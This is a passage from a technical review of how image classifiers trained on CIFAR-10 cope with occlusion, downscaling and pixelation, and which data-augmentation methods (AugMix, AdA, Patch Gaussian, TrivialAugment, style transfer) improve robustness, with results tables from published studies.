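The third step works because no single classifier was best at every severity. For example, a model trained with up to 60% of the image covered did best on test images with about 60% covered. Gijzen and colleagues summarise performance across severities as the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of the image covered. Their system improved this score by 18.5 points over standard training on covered images.

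Cutout on CIFAR-10 never covers more than a quarter of the image. If the same pattern holds for cutout, a network trained with a 16-pixel square would be poorly prepared for objects that are more than half hidden. Anyone who expects strong occlusion should therefore mask larger areas during training, even if this lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat.

### A test procedure for CIFAR-10

CutMix and FMix are the best-supported choices for training, with Mixup added if noise is also likely. Cutout with squares of varying size is a simpler alternative. The following test, with suggested settings, can compare networks trained with these methods to one trained on flips and crops.

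1. **Vary the covered area.** Use squares with sides of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 pixels, which cover 6%, 14%, 25%, 39% and 56% of the image. Keep each square entirely inside the image so that these figures are exact, and save the positions so that every network gets the same test.

2. **Use several fillers.** Test the average colour, black, random pixels and pieces of CIFAR-100 pictures that don't resemble any of the ten classes. At least one filler should be absent from training. A network trained with Cutout has already seen squares of average colour, so its score on them shows how well it handles a familiar distortion.

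3. **Change the shape but not the area.** A quarter of the image can disappear behind one 16-pixel square, four separate 8-pixel squares, irregular blobs, or stripes two pixels wide and eight pixels apart from start to start. If accuracy varies a lot between these, the shape of the occluder is part of the problem.

4. **Compare the centre with the border.** A central 16-pixel square covers 25% of the image, and a frame two pixels wide covers 23%. The square usually hides the object and the frame usually hides background, so the difference shows how much the network depends on each.

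5. **Count the wrong answers by class.** Train each version five times. If most of the additional errors name one class in every run, try another filler before concluding that the network needs more of the object.

6. **Ask people.** None of these experiments tested people on covered CIFAR-10 images, so collect human answers with the same procedure as for choosing a severity range.

7. **Check the other distortions.** Report clean accuracy and the results for noise and blur, where CutMix in particular may do harm.

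8. **Add real occlusion if possible.** Shrinking a photograph makes its blur disappear, but an object that is half hidden stays half hidden at 32 pixels. Photographs of covered birds, cats and dogs, which the dataset of Kassaw and colleagues includes, could therefore serve as a small test set after shrinking. Uncovered photographs from the same source, shrunk in the same way, would provide the baseline.

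## Downscaling and pixelation: what is lost and which training helps

Downscaling removes fine detail across the whole picture, as blur does, but it also reduces the number of pixels. Shrinking a CIFAR image from 32 to 8 pixels a side reduces it from 1,024 pixels to 64, so each new pixel replaces a 4-by-4 block. Pixelation, which enlarges the image again, restores the number of pixels but not the detail, and adds block edges that were not in the photograph.

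### What a smaller grid can represent

A pattern of light and dark bands needs at least two pixels per cycle. If shrinking turns every k pixels along a side into one, the highest spatial frequency that the new grid can represent is

$$f_{\max}=\frac{1}{2k}$$

cycles per old pixel. For k = 4, this is one cycle per 8 old pixels.

| Side after shrinking | Pixels left | Finest pattern repeats every | Cycles across the image |
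|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (strongest in CIFAR-10-C) | 400 | 3.2 old pixels | 10 |
| 16 | 256 | 4 old pixels | 8 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 old pixels | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 old pixels | 2 |

Even a pattern exactly at the limit may be lost. When each 4 by 4 block of pixels is averaged, alternating light and dark stripes, each four pixels wide, remain intact if they line up with the blocks. If the stripes are two pixels further to the right, every block is half light and half dark, and the result is an even grey.

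Finer patterns can disappear or, worse, turn into false coarser ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, if stripes repeat every five pixels and the software keeps only every fourth pixel, the samples rise and fall once every 20 original pixels. The small image then shows broad stripes that were not in the photograph. Averaging over four pixels before sampling reduces the false stripes to a quarter of their contrast.

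### Methods of shrinking and enlarging

Nearest-neighbour resizing copies only the closest original pixel, so it is the method most prone to aliasing. A box filter averages the whole block of original pixels that each new pixel covers. Bilinear interpolation averages the four nearest pixels, weighted by distance, and bicubic interpolation fits a smooth surface to the nearest 16.

Downscaling methods with the same name can work differently in different image libraries. When Pillow shrinks a picture, it widens its bilinear and bicubic filters to cover all the pixels being merged. OpenCV uses only the nearest four pixels for bilinear and 16 for bicubic, so its bilinear method ignores most of the picture when it shrinks each side to a quarter of its length. Even nearest neighbour differs between the two. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) used it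 to shrink an artificial 6 by 6 pixel image to 3 by 3. Pillow produced a completely black picture and OpenCV a completely white one.

The choice of downscaling filter matters less if the network trains on images shrunk with the same filter. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, shrank ImageNet to 32 by 32 pixels with six Pillow filters and trained a small Wide ResNet on each version. Five filters gave very similar accuracy, and the sixth, nearest neighbour, gave the worst accuracy at every learning rate they tried.

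Changing the resizing method between training and testing can also affect accuracy. Wang's team tested a ResNet-50 trained on photographs resized with Pillow's bilinear filter. It scored 77.4% with that filter, 76.8% with Pillow's nearest neighbour and 78.0% with OpenCV's bilinear method. Another ResNet-50 in the same study fell from 75.6% to 70.6% when they switched to nearest neighbour. These photographs were still 256 pixels wide after resizing, so we can't infer from these results how large the effect would be at 8 pixels. *Jointly Resampling and Reconstructing Corrupted Images for Image Classification* (2022) also found that the interpolation used in training and testing strongly affects accuracy, especially when parts of the image are missing.

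Enlarging the shrunken image can also add edges that were not in the original. CIFAR-10-C pixelates with Pillow's box filter in both directions, and *STEERAGE* (2019), a study of automatic network design, notes that this filter works as nearest neighbour when it enlarges. Suppose brightness rises evenly across a photograph by 8 levels per pixel. After the photograph is shrunk to 8 pixels across and enlarged in this way, brightness is constant inside each block and jumps by 32 levels at each border, which turns the gentle slope into seven straight edges. Bicubic enlargement would smooth out the jumps, making the result look more like a blurred photograph.

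### Pixelation in the Yin experiment

Training methods that help with blur do not necessarily help with pixelation. The table shows Yin and colleagues' results on both datasets, averaged over the five severities. They did not report results for an adversarially trained network on ImageNet.

| Network | Pixelated CIFAR-10 | Points below clean accuracy | Pixelated ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2 | 23.1 | 58.3 |
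| Noise-trained | 89.8 | 3.9 | 61.7 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3 | 1.9 | – |
| Low-pass filter | 91.6 | 0.8 | 67.9 |
| High-pass filter | 62.3 | 31.4 | 52.4 |
| AutoAugment | 70.7 | 26.3 | 68.1 |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment was the best of the three augmentations on four of the five blurs, but on pixelation it scored 2.5 points below the ordinary network. That gap could be chance, since each figure comes from one training run. Noise training was a poor choice against defocus and motion blur, but it beat AutoAugment by 19 points on pixelation, a difference too large to dismiss as chance.

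AutoAugment would therefore be a poor choice for handling lost detail in CIFAR-sized camera images that software has enlarged into blocks. It would suit ImageNet better, where it gained ten points on pixelation while noise training gained only three or four.

#### Possible explanations

The best-tested explanation is that pixelation mainly disturbs high frequencies, and training with noise makes a network less sensitive to them. Filtering results support this. Removing high frequencies before classification almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while removing low frequencies increased it.

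This near-immunity probably wouldn't last under stronger pixelation. Even at the strongest pixelation in CIFAR-10-C, an image can represent up to ten cycles across its width, while the low-pass filter keeps only seven, so the benchmark mostly damages detail that the filtered network never receives. An image 8 pixels wide can represent only four cycles, so it would also lack patterns that this network relies on.

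Another possibility is that false edges do more damage than missing detail. Among the blurs, noise training helped most with glass blur, which also adds fine structure, and not with defocus blur, which mainly removes detail. Perhaps a network trained on noise learns to ignore meaningless detail but not to manage when real detail is missing. But this idea comes from comparing a few distortions after the fact, and Jang and Tong's networks, which were trained on smooth blur, also improved on pixelation. An easy direct test would be to shrink the test images once, enlarge them with both nearest neighbour and bicubic interpolation, and see whether noise training helps only with the blocky nearest neighbour versions.

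There is less evidence about AutoAugment. Its operations move, recolour or soften a picture, but none of them divides it into blocks, which may be why it didn't help on CIFAR-10. That doesn't explain the gain on ImageNet, where AutoAugment uses a different mixture of operations and the blocks are up to four pixels wide instead of one or two. Nobody seems to have tested these two differences separately.

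### Networks trained on 16-pixel and 8-pixel images

Researchers can find out how much class information a small image still contains by training a network on images of that size. Tan and Gao (2023) did this with CIFAR-10 in *An Enhanced Low-Resolution Image Recognition Method for Traffic Environments*. They shrank the images, enlarged them with bicubic interpolation and added Gaussian noise to imitate a poor camera. They tested each network at the resolution it was trained on, with flips and crops.

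| Network | 32 pixels | 16 pixels | 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, no shortcuts | 90.1 | 84.5 | 68.7 |
| ResNet, 20 layers | 91.3 | 85.7 | 69.7 |
| ResNet, 38 layers, eight times as wide | 95.0 | – | 74.5 |

The 20-layer ResNet lost less than six percentage points of accuracy when the image's side length was halved, and another 16 when it was halved again. A much larger network recovered about five points at 8 pixels per side. Even with 64 pixels in total and some noise, a network can classify about three in four images correctly.

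An older and simpler network did slightly better at 8 pixels than the 20-layer ResNet, although it worked in greyscale. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Studying Very Low Resolution Recognition Using Deep Networks*, shrank CIFAR-10 images to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged them into blocks with nearest-neighbour interpolation. Their basic five-layer network reached 72.5% accuracy, against 85.6% on full-size greyscale images. The noise that Tan and Gao added probably accounts for part of the ResNet's lower accuracy.

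#### Learning from the full-size images

The original photographs are available during training, even if a camera will later deliver only small ones. Wang, Chang and colleagues used them in three steps, and accuracy at 8 pixels rose with each:

1. They first trained the convolutional layers to reconstruct the full-size image from the shrunken one, then replaced the reconstruction layer with a classifier and continued training. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.9%.
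2. During the reconstruction stage, the same layers also learned to reproduce full-size images from full-size input. Accuracy rose to 78.3%.
3. They gave small and full-size images separate filters for part of each layer and let them share the rest. Accuracy rose to 81.2%.

Together these steps recovered about two thirds of the 13 points lost by shrinking the images. The number of shared filters was chosen by comparing error rates, apparently on the test images, so the last gain may be slightly inflated. The second step is simpler than the third and accounts for more of the improvement.

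Tan and Gao instead used the full-size originals to train a large network, the teacher, and then trained the small network to imitate its predictions and the areas it responded to. This raised accuracy at 8 pixels from 71.1% to 72.2%. However, the same small network without a teacher scored 69.7% in their other experiments, so an improvement of one point is weak evidence that the teacher helps.

#### A thousand classes at 16 pixels

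Chrabaszcz and colleagues shrank all of ImageNet with a box filter and trained Wide ResNets adapted to each size. The best networks reached 67.7% accuracy at 64×64 pixels, 59.0% at 32×32 and 40.1% at 16×16. The 32×32 result matches AlexNet's accuracy on photographs with about 50 times as many pixels. Networks trained on small images can evidently classify many of them correctly, which makes the results for networks trained only on large images look worse.

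### When training and test sizes differ

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, trained a ResNet-50 on 224-pixel ImageNet crops and tested it at other sizes without scaling the smaller images back up. It scored 77.0% at 224 pixels, 65.4% at 128 and 29.4% at 64. The Wide ResNet trained at 64 pixels scored more than twice as high at that size. The designs differ, so the comparison is inexact, but most of the loss at 64 pixels must come from the mismatch between training and test sizes rather than from missing information.

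*Learning to Learn Parameterized Classification Networks for Scalable Input Images* (2020) varied the training size for a single design, ResNet-18.

| Trained at | Tested at 320 | Tested at 224 | Tested at 128 | Tested at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels | 72.6 | 67.4 | 45.9 | 11.7 |
| 224 pixels | 72.4 | 71.0 | 56.9 | 20.4 |
| 192 pixels | 71.1 | 71.3 | 60.5 | 25.1 |

Training on smaller images more than doubled accuracy at 64 pixels and reduced it only slightly at 320. More detailed training images, which are usually considered better, made the network less accurate on small images.

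Touvron and colleagues identify two causes. One is the apparent size of objects. ImageNet training cuts a random piece from each photograph and enlarges it, while testing uses nearly the whole photograph. The ratio of an object's size in testing to its size in training is

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}}=\sigma\,\frac{K_{\text{test}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

where σ² is the share of the photograph's area in the training crop, K_test is the width of the resized test photograph before its central crop, and K_train is the width of the training crop. With the usual settings, the ratio averages about 0.8, so test objects look too small. A larger test image compensates for this, and the ResNet-50 did best at 288 pixels, with 78.4%. *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) again found the best accuracy above the training resolution.

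CIFAR's default crops don't enlarge anything, so the ratio of object size at test time to object size in training is 1 for ordinary test images. It falls to 0.25 if an 8-pixel image goes into a network trained at 32 pixels without being enlarged first. A cat 24 pixels wide becomes 6 pixels wide, a size that was absent from the training images.

The other cause is a shift in the network's internal values. At 224 pixels, the ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps over 49 positions (7 by 7). At 64 pixels, it averages over only four. The share of averages that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rises from 1.2% to 11.9%. The final layer has not learned to handle such values. In a Wide ResNet for CIFAR, an 8-pixel input would likewise shrink the last feature maps from 8 by 8 positions to 2 by 2.

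Their remedy is to retrain only the last batch normalisation layer and the classifier at the test size. A ResNet-50 trained at 128 pixels and adjusted this way reached 77.1% accuracy at 224 pixels. They developed the method for test images larger than the training images, so it is promising but unproven for smaller ones. Enlarging each test image to the training size avoids both problems in their simplest form, but the enlarged image still lacks detail and, depending on the enlargement method, may look blocky.

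### Training on several resolutions

If test images will vary in size, training images can too. *Adaptive Resolution Residual Networks* (Demeule, Sandhu and Berseth, 2024) builds support for varying image sizes into the network. The network separates an image into levels of detail by smoothing it, subtracting the smooth version from the original to isolate the finest detail, and repeating this on the smooth version. Each level has its own block of layers, and the network skips the blocks for detail that a small image doesn't contain.

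Demeule and colleagues' network randomly ignores the finest levels of detail during training, which has nearly the same effect as randomly shrinking the image. They trained it on full-size images from CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, then tested it at lower sizes. Randomly dropping detail sometimes doubled accuracy at a low resolution and did not reduce it at full size. The complete method also did better than ordinary ResNets and Wide ResNets, which were trained only on full-size images and tested on enlarged versions of the small ones. An ordinary network trained on randomly shrunken images would be a fairer comparison, and might achieve much of the same gain with less effort.

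A network trained for several resolutions may gain accuracy at some and lose it at others. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) reports that joint training raised accuracy at high resolutions and lowered it at the lowest. Reducing the difference in apparent object size between training and testing weakened both effects, so part of the trade-off seems to come from the random crops used in ImageNet training.

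For CIFAR-10, a reasonable starting point is to leave half of the images in each class at full size and shrink the rest to a random side length between 8 and 24 pixels. Enlarging some of the shrunken images with nearest-neighbour interpolation and others with bicubic interpolation would prepare the network for both blocky and smooth images. These proportions still need testing. Because this method trains directly on pixelation, anyone who wants to keep pixelation as a held-out distortion can train with noise or the benchmark's other distortions instead, which also helps.

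### Large vision models on small images

Far more training data has not solved the problem. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 versions of ten vision-language models on 15 datasets. These models learn from captioned pictures and classify a new picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. The researchers shrank each image with bicubic interpolation, then enlarged it to the model's input size.

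One of the stronger small models, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, averaged 69.6% accuracy at 224 pixels, 68.8% at 128, 65.2% at 64, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, already small enough to cause such a model trouble. But many of the datasets require fine distinctions, such as between types of aircraft, so accuracy would probably drop less on ten broad classes.

Larger models coped better with downscaled images, and the quality of the training data mattered more than the quantity. Models built for inputs larger than 224 pixels did worse, perhaps because the small images had to be enlarged further. Early layers deviated more from their normal response than deeper layers did. Many of the errors were reasonable, such as mistaking one fruit for another.

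Pathak and colleagues then added small trainable corrections to the early and later layers without changing the original weights. The corrected model learned to give shrunken images the same internal representation that the original model gives full-size ones. At 16 pixels, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 31.3% for the EVA model and from 23.4% to 30.2% for MetaCLIP. At full size, the two models' accuracy fell by 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively.

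The range of training image sizes also mattered here. Training only on images of 16 to 32 pixels improved the benchmark's robustness score at 16 pixels but not at 32. Adding images of up to 128 pixels improved the score at both sizes. Retraining part of the original network made it less robust than before.

Pathak and colleagues tested five super-resolution programs, which invent missing image detail, on the EVA model, and all of them lowered accuracy. At 16 pixels, the best one reduced it from 25.0% to 20.9% and the worst to 8.8%. (The baseline is lower than before because they prepared the images differently for this test.) This doesn't contradict the 2016 experiment, in which learning to reconstruct images helped, because that network then learned to classify using the same layers, whereas EVA was already trained and had not learned to discount invented detail.

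*Res-Bench* (2025) extends such tests to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. It measures a model's accuracy and how much that accuracy changes with resolution. Earlier benchmarks for these models contained images of different sizes but did not measure how size affected the score.

### Several sizes at once

Stanislav Fort's multi-resolution ensemble (2024) shrinks an image to several lower resolutions, shifts the copies slightly at random, adds noise and stacks them as extra colour channels. Four copies would make 12 channels instead of three. The network classifies the whole stack together, so a disturbance in the fine detail of one copy may matter less if the smaller copies still show the broad shapes.

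Fort built the method to resist adversarial perturbations, and its results against them are not evidence about pixelation. If the camera delivers only 8 by 8 pixels, every copy of the image lacks the same detail. Any benefit on pixelated images could also come from the added noise, so a fair test would include an ordinary network trained with the same noise.

### What to record in a test

"Accuracy at 8 pixels" can describe several different experiments. *The Limits of Closed-Form Couplings for Few-Step Generation* (2026), a study of image generators, is a good model for reporting the first half of the process: it made 16-pixel CIFAR images by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and 24-pixel ones with Pillow's area filter, because 32 is not a multiple of 24. A classification test needs four entries:

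1. **The factor.** Give the side before and after shrinking. "Four times smaller" could mean a quarter of the side or a quarter of the pixels.
2. **The shrinking filter.** Name the method, the library and its version. A box filter is a sensible default for whole-number factors. Nearest neighbour adds aliasing, which makes the test harder for a reason unrelated to the number of pixels.
3. **The enlargement.** Nearest neighbour produces blocks, and bicubic interpolation produces a smooth image. Testing both on the same shrunken images shows how much of the loss comes from false edges.
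4. **The image that the network receives.** If it receives the small image directly, objects appear smaller and the last maps have fewer positions. If it receives the enlarged image, these two problems disappear. A result from one arrangement is a poor prediction for the other.

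## Combining augmentations for several distortions at once

The same camera may produce blurred, noisy and foggy pictures, and no simple augmentation helps with all of them. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training with noise helped classifiers handle pixelation but made them worse at handling contrast changes, while AutoAugment helped with contrast changes but not with pixelation. General-purpose methods therefore combine many operations. This usually works, though some combinations do worse than the individual operations used alone.

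### AutoAugment

AutoAugment is a fixed list of image changes that a search program found. The program trained many small networks with different combinations of operations, such as rotation, shearing and colour changes, and kept the combinations that gave the best accuracy on clean validation images. The list for CIFAR-10 has 25 pairs of operations, each operation with its own strength and probability. On every pass, each training image goes through one pair, chosen at random.

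AutoAugment's search did not reward accuracy on distorted images, so the large gain on CIFAR-10-C was a by-product. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the operations. In their ImageNet heat maps, the network trained with AutoAugment makes few errors across the widest range of low and middle frequencies, but it is still more sensitive than the ordinarily trained network at some frequencies.

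### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues replaced the search with random choices. Their method, AugMix, treats each training image x as follows:

1. Make three altered copies. Each copy goes through its own chain of one to three operations, such as rotating, shifting, reducing the number of colour levels or stretching the colours to the full range. The operations and their strengths are random.
2. Blend the three copies with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
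3. Blend the result with the original image, using a random share m between 0 and 1:
$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second mixed image, and let the network classify the original and both mixtures.
5. Penalise the network for errors on the original and for disagreement between its three predictions.

If m is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixed image is 40% original, and the three chains contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. A long chain can distort a small picture beyond recognition, but the blending keeps part of the original visible.

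The predictions p₀, p₁ and p₂ are lists of ten probabilities, one per class. With M as their average, the loss is

$$L(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\Big]$$

L is the usual classification loss for the correct label y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues set λ to 12, so disagreement between predictions adds heavily to the loss. For example, the loss increases if the network classifies the original as a cat and a mixture as a dog, even though the label enters only the first term.

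Their ablation on CIFAR-10-C adds the parts one at a time:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 |
| Random chains of operations | 17.0 |
| Random chains and the consistency penalty | 14.7 |
| Full AugMix, with mixing | 11.2 |

Random chains alone account for almost two thirds of the improvement. They also require the least computation, since the penalty requires the network to process three images instead of one.

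#### AugMix and distorting networks

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) compared AugMix with DeepAugment and the paper's own method, AdversarialAugment (AdA). Like DeepAugment, AdA sends training images through another network with altered weights, but it searches for the alteration that most misleads the classifier. It can change each layer's weights by at most 1.5% in overall size, and a similarity check guards against images that have lost their content.

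They trained a 50-layer ResNet with each method and several combinations. The table shows accuracies converted from their errors. The last column is for the model trained with all three methods, using ten DeepAugment versions of every training image. The new photographs are the undistorted test set that Recht and colleagues built.

| Test images | Ordinary | AugMix | AdA | AdA and AugMix | All three |
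|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| New photographs | 89.7 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 87.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 41.7 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 83.6 | 91.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 94.3 | 94.1 |
| Glass blur | 55.3 | 67.2 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Pixelation | 75.3 | 79.9 | 93.3 | 88.1 | 92.3 |
| Contrast | 82.8 | 93.7 | 89.0 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 91.3 |
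| Average of 15 types | 74.8 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 91.2 | 92.2 |

AugMix improved accuracy on all 15 distortion types, including contrast and fog, where noise training lowers it. Its gain on pixelation was small. Combining AugMix with AdA raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by nine points but lowered it on pixelation by five, so using two good general methods together can still reduce accuracy on a particular distortion.

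Combining all three gives the best CIFAR-10-C average but the worst accuracy on undistorted pictures. On the new photographs, the combination scored two points below the ordinary network, although that set has only about 2,000 images. AdA with AugMix is the safer choice for mostly normal pictures, since its CIFAR-10-C average is only one point lower.

### Patch Gaussian

Cutout raises clean accuracy but does little against noise, while training with noise improves robustness to noise but lowers clean accuracy. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) combines the two by adding Gaussian noise only inside a randomly placed square.

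The side length of the square and the maximum strength of the noise control the method. A very large square turns it into ordinary noise training. Very strong noise wipes out the pixels inside the square, which is nearly the same as Cutout.

For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Lopes and colleagues added noise to a square patch 25 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of up to 1.0 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. When they added noise to the whole image, they used a standard deviation of at most 0.1. The noise in the patch can be ten times as strong because the rest of the image still shows the object. If the patch may extend past the edge of the image, as in Cutout, it covers about 40% of the image on average and at most 61%.

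The network becomes less sensitive to high-frequency noise, as with ordinary noise training, but can still use informative fine detail. Lopes and colleagues report better accuracy on both clean and distorted images, and also combined the method successfully with AutoAugment.

Siedel and colleagues provide separate evidence for noise in patches. They compared a WRN-28-4 trained with Random Erasing alone to one trained with Random Erasing and patches of noise. The training noise excluded the types used in the test. Adding the patches raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 72.9% to 85.0% and hardly changed clean accuracy (95.9% to 95.8%). On CIFAR-100, the noise lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, so using patches reduces the loss of clean accuracy but does not always prevent it.

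### The cost in clean accuracy

Making a classifier robust to distortions does not have to reduce its accuracy on clean images, although some methods do. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, AutoAugment raised clean accuracy from 96.3% to 96.9%, while noise training lowered it to 93.7% and adversarial training to 87.3%.

Whether a loss of accuracy on clean images is acceptable depends on the share of distorted images the classifier will receive. Noise training lost 2.6 points on clean images and gained 5.6 on the average distorted image, so it raises overall accuracy if more than about 31% of the images are distorted. For adversarial training, which lost 9.0 points and gained 3.7, the threshold is 71%. Both thresholds assume the benchmark's mixture of distortions, and a user with many foggy pictures would need different ones.

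How much clean accuracy adversarial training sacrifices also depends on the amount of training data. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, lists two networks of the same large design from one paper, both trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in every colour value. The network trained only on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 85.3% on clean images and 76.4% on distorted ones. The network trained with extra data reaches 91.1% and 81.8%. Both are still well below networks trained with AugMix on distorted images, so adversarial training alone remains a poor choice for someone worried only about distortions.

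Adversarial training can be useful when combined with other augmentations. In the same list, an 18-layer ResNet trained with AugMix but no consistency penalty scores 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding a form of adversarial training that limits how different an image may look raises this to 88.5% and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

### Style transfer, synthetic images and TrivialAugment

In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the highest result discussed here, and 97.01% on clean images. The gap is 3.5 points, compared with 23 points for their baseline. People score about 94% on undistorted CIFAR-10 images, so this benchmark leaves little room for improvement, at least at its fairly mild settings for blur and pixelation.

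Their method has three main parts:

- **TrivialAugment** picks one operation and one strength at random for each image. Its usual operations include brightness and contrast, so a good result on those two distortions may be partly due to direct training.
- **Synthetic images** come from a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Siedel and colleagues used a million generated images with CIFAR-10 labels and filled about half of each batch with them.
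- **Style transfer** repaints some of the images in the style of one of 1,000 paintings.

For style transfer, one network converts the photograph and the painting into internal maps, c and s. The method then gives the photograph's maps the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's:

$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

The method uses the same arithmetic as batch normalisation, except that the new mean and spread come from a painting. A second network then turns the result back into a picture. Because the networks work better on larger pictures, the researchers enlarge each CIFAR image to 224 pixels before repainting it and shrink it afterwards.

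Repainting makes generated images look much less like real ones. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between two collections of images, rose from 2.5 to 52.0 when every synthetic CIFAR-10 image was repainted. Repainting still improved training, and Siedel and colleagues think this is because generated images have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, which style transfer hides. The experiments on texture and shape suggest a simpler possibility, that the gain comes from the variety of styles.

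#### How much each part contributes

These are their results on CIFAR-10 after 300 training passes. Each row is the best of three runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

| Training in addition to flips and crops | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.6 | 71.6 |
| Synthetic images | 95.8 | 72.8 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 96.6 | 74.6 |
| AugMix | 95.8 | 86.6 |
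| TrivialAugment | 96.8 | 87.1 |
| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and patches of noise | 96.8 | 91.7 |
| TrivialAugment, style transfer and synthetic images | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| All five | 96.5 | 92.4 |

TrivialAugment with Random Erasing and noise did as well as the more elaborate combination with style transfer and synthetic images. Using all five methods together added less than one point. Doubling the training to 600 passes over the data added another 1.1 points, which brought the result to 93.54%.

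For CIFAR-10, the simple combination therefore looks like the best starting point, because it needs no other network and includes augmentations against both noise and occlusion. The case for style transfer is stronger on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-pixel images, the simple combination reached 40.3% on distorted images, while TrivialAugment with style transfer and synthetic images reached 49.3%.

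Style transfer also slows training. One pass through CIFAR-100, which is as large as CIFAR-10, took 18 seconds with ordinary training and 48 seconds with style transfer. At those speeds, 300 ordinary passes take an hour and a half, and 600 passes with style transfer take eight hours.

#### Combinations that fail

Adding Mixup and CutMix to TrivialAugment, style transfer and synthetic images lowered both clean and distorted accuracy. Both fell by about half a point on CIFAR-10, and distorted accuracy fell by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. Yet Mixup and CutMix are both useful alone, and other recipes combine them with TrivialAugment. One possible reason for the drop is that synthetic, stylized images mixed with other images are too hard to learn from, but the experiment did not test this.

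The consistency penalty from AugMix also stopped being useful. It changed accuracy on distorted images by +0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and −0.8 on CIFAR-100, although the network processed three times as many images. The penalty had helped in experiments by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, where random chains of augmentations were the only other protection. Perhaps strong augmentation already trains the network to predict the same class for different versions of a picture, so the penalty adds little.

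### The RobustBench list

As of August 2025, two methods shared first place on RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard with 92.78% accuracy. One is an ensemble of networks, each with 95% of its weights removed. The other, NoisyMix, combines AugMix and its consistency penalty with noise and blending inside the network. The AdA combination with all three methods follows at 92.17%. AugMix reaches 89.09% with its best network, and a standard WRN-28-10 reaches 73.46%.

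The newest entries on that list date from 2022, so its top score is not a reliable guide to the best current method. Siedel and colleagues retrained NoisyMix for 600 passes to compare it more fairly with their own network. NoisyMix reached 92.8%, only 0.7 points below their network.

### Selecting robust filters

*Suppress and Diversify*, published in August 2026, adds a step to ordinary training that works alongside any augmentation. It concerns the filters in the first part of the network:

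1. During the first five passes, compare each filter's response to clean images with its response to distorted copies, and remember the set of filters whose responses change least.
2. Keep the more stable half of that set. Replace the other half with altered copies of the stable filters, made by shuffling their channels and flipping or transposing their weights.
3. Freeze all these filters and train the rest of the network as usual.

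The last step resembles the freezing experiments of Yang and colleagues, which also limited the training of early layers. Here too, part of the benefit may come from freezing itself.

The method has results on ImageNet-C but none on CIFAR-10-C. It lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 72.4%, and that of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix from 72.8% to 68.1%. It also lowered the mCE of networks trained with Mixup, CutMix or TrivialAugment. In eight repetitions with an 18-layer ResNet, average accuracy on distorted images ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, compared with a baseline of 32.9%.

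Clean accuracy fell by more than one percentage point in each of these ResNet-50 comparisons, for example from 75.7% to 74.5% without extra augmentation. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and recovered most of the lost accuracy by also keeping an ordinary network and using the strength of the first layer's response to choose which network classifies each image. This restored clean accuracy to 75.6% but requires storing two networks.

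Gains on some distortions still come with losses on others. For a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, the method reduced the corruption error from 80.7% to 54.7% on pixelation and from 67.5% to 57.0% on Gaussian noise, but raised it from 48.8% to 52.5% on fog and from 46.4% to 50.2% on brightness. The stable filters may be those that ignore fine detail, which would explain why the pattern closely resembles that of noise training.

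### Dividing the training set among distortions

Someone who knows which distortions to expect can also train on them directly. With several distortions, the practical problem is working out how many training images each one needs.

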